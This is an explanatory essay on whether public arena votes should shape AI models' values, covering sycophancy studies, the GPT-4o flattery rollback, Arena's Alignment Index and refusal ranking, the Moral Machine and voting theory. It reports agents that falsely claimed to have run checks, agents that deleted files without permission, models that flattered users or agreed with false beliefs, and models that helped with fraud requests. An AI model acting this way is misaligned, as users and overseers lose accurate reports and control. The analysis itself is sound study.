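The difference is small, and the researchers deliberately picked values that were likely to encourage agreement. Twenty randomly picked values had effects in both directions. Still, the experiment shows that replacing voters with an AI judge doesn't by itself remove the pressure to flatter.

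A model can also become more flattering after training, when it is given information about the user. The team tested 14 models with and without a one-paragraph description of the user placed before the question. The description raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Arena voters would rarely notice this, since the models they compare presumably have no information about them beyond the conversation.

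### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-known case of flattery in a released model involved ratings people gave inside a product rather than in an arena. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Users soon posted ChatGPT replies that praised absurd business plans and applauded someone who claimed to have stopped taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

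OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's usual tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this, and it released the update anyway.

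A user who gives a thumbs-up sees only one answer, while an arena voter sees two. Someone who reads a flattering answer beside a frank one may notice the flattery, although the 23.4-point lean in Arena's data suggests that many people choose it anyway. OpenAI also said that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Arenas share this weakness, perhaps to a greater degree. A person may enjoy one compliment from a chatbot but tire of them after a week, and the typical arena vote in early 2024 followed a single question.

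The episode shows that user ratings can help push a model toward flattery, at least when combined with other changes. It is weaker evidence about arena votes because OpenAI did not separate the effect of the new reward from the rest of the update.

### What Arena's Alignment Index measures

Voters can reward honesty only when they can check it. If an agent falsely reports that it tested a website and found no errors, most people will believe it, and they may prefer it to a rival that admits it ran out of time. Arena introduced the Alignment Index on 8 October 2026 to detect failures like this in records of what agents did.

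The index covers 27 models and 90,000 sessions in which people gave agents real work. According to Arena's summary, agents deleted files without permission and reported checks they never ran, among other unauthorized actions and false claims. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models, and newer generations generally did better than older ones.

Votes do not appear to enter the index. Arena's summary and changelog entry describe failures found in sessions and do not mention votes, though they do not rule them out. Visitors still have some influence because they choose what the agents work on. In one week of Agent Mode, Arena counted 160,480 tasks, and the largest group, 17.5%, involved writing code. An agent that is careful with code but careless with a customer list might therefore look better than it should.

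Arena's separate ranking of agents, which opened in June 2026, is closer to a vote because it uses signs of whether users are satisfied, such as downloading the files, asking the agent to try again or expressing disapproval. Scores based on these signs also need careful design. Until 30 September, one score gave agents credit for fixing a mistake after a user corrected them, so an agent that made no mistakes got no credit on that score.

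On 3 December, Arena published a ranking in which refusing counts as success. According to ifeng, Arena drew on 180,000 real conversations to choose 735 requests that a model ought to refuse, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. Fifteen open-weight models each attempted every request five times without internet access, and other AI models judged whether the tested models had helped.

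On average, the models complied with the request in about 15% of attempts. Rates ranged from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, made by the American company Thinking Machines, to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. Given five attempts at each request, M3.1 Flash complied at least once with 68.3% of them. If every attempt had the same independent 44.2% chance of compliance, that figure would be about 95%, so the model seems to refuse some requests consistently and comply with others repeatedly. Arena calls the ranking a preview and has not yet tested closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini.

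Models that began by using a tool went on to help in 26.9% of cases, compared with 2.1% for those that began by replying in words. In 29.5% of cases, the model took some action before refusing, so a voter who read only the final reply would have seen the refusal but not the action.

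## Whether public votes should shape a model's values

Training on public votes already changes what a model refuses and how readily it agrees with its users. Whether it should is a separate question. A model's values are the standards it follows, such as what it refuses, how honest it is and whose interests it considers. Somebody has to choose these standards, and there are good reasons to involve the public.

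### The case for votes

Arena voters judge answers to requests they made themselves, so they know what they wanted and whether they got it. They quickly notice when a model refuses harmless requests, a problem that the people who write the model's rules can easily miss. Votes cost an arena very little, and the arena can publish them so that anyone can check the conclusions drawn from them.

The usual alternative to public voting is to have a company's staff write rules and hired labelers, or an AI model, apply them. Some companies publish their rules, but users rarely have a say in them. A small team may not foresee what people in other countries will ask, and a labeler who faithfully follows the rules passes on the team's mistakes.

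There is also a mathematical argument for using public votes. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority vote can be much more reliable than the individual voters. If each of 101 voters independently has a 60% chance of picking the better of two options, the majority picks it about 98% of the time. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) cites a similar hope for moral questions, that one person's unusual mistakes will cancel out when a machine combines many people's views.

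The argument works in reverse when voters share a mistake. If each has only a 40% chance of picking the better option, the majority picks it about 2% of the time, and adding voters lowers that chance further. Flattery may be an example, since Arena's voters most strongly favored the agreeable answer when a user was wrong about a relationship.

### Users, and the people they write about

Arena voters choose the better of two answers, which is different from deciding how a model should treat everyone who makes a similar request. People can answer those two questions differently without contradicting themselves. Someone might laugh at a chatbot's cruel joke about a celebrity and still think that chatbots shouldn't mock people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking users whether they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted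 short stories. Most might say yes, but that wouldn't settle whether the model should write them.

An arena could ask voters a second question about the model's conduct. HUMAINE did, but its participants had everyday conversations, which contained little evidence for judging conduct. To get useful answers, a site would have to show voters difficult cases. It would then be running a survey on prompts that voters didn't write, and would lose one of the main advantages of an arena.

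Votes also leave out people who are affected by an answer but never see it. Suppose a landlord asks for a letter that will frighten a tenant into leaving. One chatbot writes it and the other explains the tenant's rights. The landlord then votes on which response is better, without the tenant's knowledge.

The best reply, that a large enough electorate includes everyone because tenants use chatbots too, fails because arena votes come from the person who made the request. The landlord votes for the threatening letter, and on another day the tenant votes for an unfair letter to the landlord. Both votes teach a model to take the side of whoever is typing, so together they don't make it fair. The reply would work if people voted on a rule before they knew which side of it they would be on, as in the thought experiment the economist John Harsanyi used to argue for counting everyone's interests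 equally.

A company's rules don't give the tenant a vote either, but the people who write the rules can consider the tenant's interests, and the law sometimes requires them to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people a harm would affect most, or even giving them a veto. This would be difficult in an arena because its operators don't know who those people are.

### Whether a click records a preference

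A vote may not show what the voter wants. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should check whether people's answers are preferences before deciding how to combine them. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a model against a reward model.) People often answer survey questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same question months apart, their answers on some issues changed almost at random. On unfamiliar questions, people also make up a view on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

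Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of this in two AI datasets by finding cases where one person had scored the same or nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, which uses a 100-point scale, one participant scored a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. When one person rated two requests that meant the same thing, the ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

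These inconsistencies affected the overall results. The more consistent half of the raters scored requests 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale could explain part of this, since someone who rates everything 100 is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also haven't shown that removing these raters would produce a better reward model.

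The evidence comes from people giving scores, whereas arenas ask voters to choose between answers. A person can use a 100-point scale erratically and still know which of two answers they prefer. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They expect judgments of political neutrality or emotional support to be less stable, and those votes would matter most for a model's values. An arena could measure this instability by showing some voters the same pair again a few weeks later. Random changes of mind would mostly cancel out over many votes, but changes caused by the wording or layout of the page would not.

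Voters can also have stable preferences that they would reject after some thought. Someone may choose the flattering answer every time and still say, when asked, that they want a chatbot to correct them. Hired labelers often work quickly too, so this is as much an argument for slower procedures as against public votes.

### Preferences or standards

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target even when they are stable and considered. People usually have reasons for what they prefer, and a choice alone doesn't reveal them. If a voter chose a long answer because it was honest about a risk, a reward model may learn only to favor long answers. Preferences also change over time and between situations, and some are for things that nobody should help with.

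They propose that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its role, which everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate. A general chatbot should meet the standards of a good assistant, who doesn't pretend to know which option is best when someone faces a hard choice, puts a person's deeper values ahead of a passing request, and may refuse to harm other people. People already judge professionals this way. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics to everyone who asks may get excellent reviews and still be a bad doctor.

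On this view, much of what developers call preference data records judgments about how well a reply meets a standard. A labeler who picks the less harmful of two replies is making what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgment. Arena votes are harder to interpret because the site doesn't tell voters which standard to use. One voter may be judging accuracy and another how enjoyable the model is to talk to.

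People also disagree about what a good assistant does. For example, they may disagree about whether a chatbot should mention that a cheaper camera is better when a user has just bought an expensive one and asks for tips. Company staff will decide such questions until someone develops a working procedure for negotiation among everyone with a stake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that preferences can serve as evidence about the right standard. They also accept training on preferences for narrow tasks where people readily trade one consideration against another, such as planning a trip. Such tasks make up a good part of what people ask chatbots to do.

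*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a model trained on preference data works from a snapshot that stays fixed while its users and society change. Written standards also go out of date, but they have the practical advantage that people can read them and propose amendments.

### The Moral Machine

The closest precedent is the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars that researchers opened in June 2016. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues call it a "serious game" in *The Moral Machine Experiment*. In one scenario, a car's brakes fail. If the car stays on course, it kills three elderly people crossing against the light. If it swerves, it kills its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred.

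Each session had 13 such dilemmas. At the end, the site showed visitors which characters they had spared and sacrificed most often and how their priorities compared with other people's, and they could share these results with friends. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

The participants selected themselves. Nearly half a million answered an optional survey, and most of those were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Among the 130 countries with at least 100 participants, the number of participants per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. Awad and colleagues warned policymakers not to treat the results as definitive evidence of what society prefers.

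Participants most strongly favored sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones. They had weaker preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people. An official German ethics code from 2017 forbids distinctions based on personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues argued that officials should know what the public thinks and be ready to explain a decision to depart from it, but they did not argue that the votes should overrule the code.

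#### From votes to a rule for cars

Noothigattu and colleagues, who included three of the researchers behind the site, proposed using the votes to make decisions for self-driving cars. They used 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million voters to estimate how much weight each voter gave to 23 features of a crash, such as the number of victims and whether they were crossing legally. They then averaged the weights across voters. A car would use these averages only if it couldn't avoid a crash and the law didn't settle what it should do. It would add up the weights for each possible outcome and choose the one with the highest total.

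In 3,000 test cases with two outcomes, the averaged weights agreed with a vote among the individual voters' models 98.2% of the time, so little was lost in the averaging. The individual models may still have been inaccurate, since each was based on only about 14 choices. In a simulation with 30 choices per voter, the estimated models picked the right winner 84.3% of the time.

Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledged that visitors to the Moral Machine might be poorly informed, and that a car perhaps shouldn't consider gender or profession at all. They also described a more promising use of the method by a food charity in Pittsburgh to decide where to send donations. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees voted, and many made as many as 100 comparisons. The resulting models predicted about 90% of the voters' choices. These voters knew the subject and included people affected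 by the decisions, which the Moral Machine could not ensure.

Philosophical critics objected to the idea of using public votes to set a machine's values. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) argues that the proposal treated a description of what people choose as a standard for what is right. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that the Moral Machine left out race and ethnicity. Including them could have built the voters' biases into cars, but the designers also made an ethical choice, without a vote, when they excluded them.

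#### When people could choose equal treatment

Every dilemma on the site made visitors choose which of two groups would die. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested the effect of adding an option to treat both groups equally. They asked about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain how designers should program self-driving cars. When participants had to choose between men and women, 87.7% chose to save women. Among those given the equal-treatment option, 97.9% chose it.

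Awad and colleagues answered in their *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the wording favored equality, because the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. Bigman and Gray had already tried a third option that mentioned killing, and it drew 16 to 27 percentage points less support on half of the questions. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) added in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that a car that ignores gender still has to hit someone, so "treat equally" doesn't specify what it should do. They gave 102 people options that specified an action, such as staying on course or choosing at random.

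| Wording of the third option | Chose it for men and women | Chose it for young and old |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups equally | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide who dies without considering personal features | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Follow a stated rule, such as staying on course | 89.5% | 41.2% |

Both the samples and the wording differ, so the table can't show exactly how much the wording contributed. But under every wording, most people rejected choosing by gender, while the preference for saving the young looks at least partly real.

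Awad and colleagues had some evidence of their own from the original site, where 585,531 users adjusted sliders to show how much each feature should matter. The users kept a strong preference for saving the young, but the most common setting for gender was the midpoint. The largest mismatch was in social status, where people's choices had favored high-status characters but on the sliders they mostly asked for equal treatment. The sliders started at positions based on each user's earlier choices, which may have made the two sets of answers look more alike than they were.

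Arena voters can declare a tie or reject both answers, but they can't choose an answer that neither model wrote. If one chatbot tells a harsh joke about a politician and the other refuses, the vote doesn't measure how many people would have liked a gentler joke.

Equal treatment is also hard to vote for because it is a property of many answers taken together. If a chatbot writes slightly warmer job references for men than for women, each reference may look fine, and a voter who sees one at a time cannot notice the difference.

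### Other ways to ask the public

Developers have also asked the public directly how models should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. They asked about 1,000 Americans, recruited to roughly match the adult population, what rules an AI system should follow. Participants could propose rules and vote on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of about 34 votes per person.

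The voting software identified groups of people who tended to vote alike and statements that were popular across the groups. The organizers turned these statements into a set of principles and trained a small model to follow them. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own principles, but the public's principles emphasized objectivity and accessibility more. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test than a similar model trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well on language and mathematics. In 2024 Anthropic added one of the project's principles, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

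In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible replies to sensitive prompts and explain their reasons. It compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, and found that the two mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI drafted changes and adopted some of them. Participants favored looser limits than the Spec's on political messages tailored to a particular audience, but OpenAI kept its restriction because of the risk of mass persuasion.

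| Procedure | Who takes part | What they are asked | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena voting | Anyone who visits | Which answer is better | Rankings, and models trained on the votes |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Which rules an AI should follow | A test model, then one principle for Claude 3 |
| Public input on the Model Spec, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | How to rank four answers, and why | The wording of OpenAI's rules |
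| Claude's new constitution, 2026 | Anthropic staff, with comments from outside experts | What the rules should say | The document Anthropic uses in training |

Both public projects had far fewer participants than an arena, but they collected people's views on conduct and produced rules that anyone can read. The companies stayed in control, because their staff merged the statements, chose the prompts and decided which disagreements to act on. OpenAI at least explained why it rejected some changes, which is roughly what Awad and colleagues asked of officials.

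Developers have not moved steadily toward public input since then. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing Claude's character and conduct. Its staff wrote the document and consulted experts instead of holding a vote. Other efforts from 2026, such as HUMAINE and Arena's December ranking of refusals, measured models but gave the public no say in the models' rules.

### What voting theory can repair

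Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences into a decision, can fix some problems that arise after votes are collected. Bradley–Terry training behaves like a Borda count, so it can favor an answer even when most voters prefer another. Many theorists would instead choose a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option head to head, but one doesn't always exist.

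Suppose a user asks whether to quit a steady job to write a novel. A chatbot could encourage the user, warn about the risks, or ask some questions first. One hundred voters rank these replies as follows:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Encourage | Warn | Ask |
| 35 | Warn | Ask | Encourage |
| 25 | Ask | Encourage | Warn |

Voters prefer encouragement to a warning by 65 to 35, a warning to questions by 75 to 25, and questions to encouragement by 60 to 40. Whichever reply the chatbot gives, a majority would have preferred a different one. The warning wins a Borda count with 110 points, against 105 for encouragement and 85 for questions, even though 65 voters prefer encouragement to a warning.

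A maximal lottery chooses a reply at random, with probabilities that prevent any rival from beating it more than half the time. In a cycle of three, each reply's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. The margins here are 50 votes between warning and asking, 20 between asking and encouraging, and 30 between encouraging and warning. The chatbot should therefore encourage 50% of the time, warn 20% and ask 30%. Against a chatbot that always warns, this mix would win

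0.5 × 65% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.3 × 25% = 50%

of votes, counting a warning against a warning as an even match. The same calculation gives 50% against either of the other replies.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing ordinary RLHF with maximal lotteries, which assign each option a probability of being chosen. The paper proves that some existing training methods, including Nash learning from human feedback, already approximate these lotteries. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it. Entering copies of an option gives no advantage, because the copies share the original's probability. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that the lottery also preserves disagreement that a single winner would hide.

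Khalaf and colleagues showed that a small change in the mix of voters can still change the lottery sharply. In LMArena's data, they looked at the five pairs of models on which language groups disagreed most. Two different groups, picked at random in proportion to their size, favored opposite models in 42% to 47% of cases. Their robust lotteries improve results for the group that does worst but make them modestly worse for the groups that do best.

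Choosing a reply at random works for the question about the novel, where all three replies are reasonable, but it is a poor way to decide whether to help with a scam. If the voters are split and the model helps in 20% of draws, a scammer who asks ten times has an 89% chance of getting help at least once. A better way of counting votes wouldn't represent the scammer's victims either, since they never voted.

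### Taste and conduct

A natural compromise is to use votes for matters of taste but not for rules of conduct. Voters would decide whether a picture of a fox should have warm or cool light, or whether a recipe should come as a list, while experts, a public panel or the law would decide when a model refuses and what it must be honest about. This fits the evidence fairly well, because users are good judges of what they find pleasant or easy to read. The proposal for self-driving cars similarly applied votes only where the law left the choice open.

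A developer could discard every answer that breaks the rules and train on votes between the ones that remain. In the landlord's case, the developer would discard the threatening letter, and voters could choose between a polite one and a plain one. But some features of an output are matters of both taste and conduct.

#### Beauty

Preferring a good-looking face in a single picture is a matter of taste. But a generator makes millions of faces, and training it on these preferences can narrow the range of people it shows. No voter chose that narrowing, which affects how people see themselves and one another.

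Votes could still settle the lighting and composition. A developer would check separately that the generator follows requests about people, and that its default faces vary when a prompt says only "a nurse". This check requires many pictures for each prompt, so pairwise comparisons can't provide it. Someone also has to decide what mix of nurses is right. The mix could reasonably match the actual workforce, match the population or be an equal split, and a panel is better suited to choosing among these than a vote between two pictures.

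#### Tone

Arena voters' preference for very positive answers is harmless when the request is for a birthday poem, but when someone describes a mole that has changed shape, a cheerful answer could make the problem sound minor even if every sentence in it is true. Developers could train tone only on votes from requests where a mistaken impression would do little harm, though a preference learned from birthday poems may still affect medical answers.

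#### Warmth

Warmth is the hardest case because people benefit from it. Someone who is grieving may need comfort more than information. But in 2025 Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues trained five language models to sound warmer and found that error rates rose by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks that included answering medical questions and resisting false claims. The warmer models were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when the users sounded sad.

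The experiment shows that a change in style can alter a model's honesty even if nobody intended it. It doesn't show how much damage votes for warmth would do, because the researchers trained the models on rewritten answers instead of public votes. Discarding dishonest answers before training may not prevent a loss of honesty, because a model can learn to be warm from honest examples and still become less honest elsewhere. A developer who trains on votes about tone would therefore have to test the model's conduct again afterwards, particularly with users who are upset and mistaken.

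Letting users set the level of warmth would avoid imposing the majority's taste on everyone. Some people would choose the warmest setting, and the chatbot would still have to tell them when a doctor should look at a mole.
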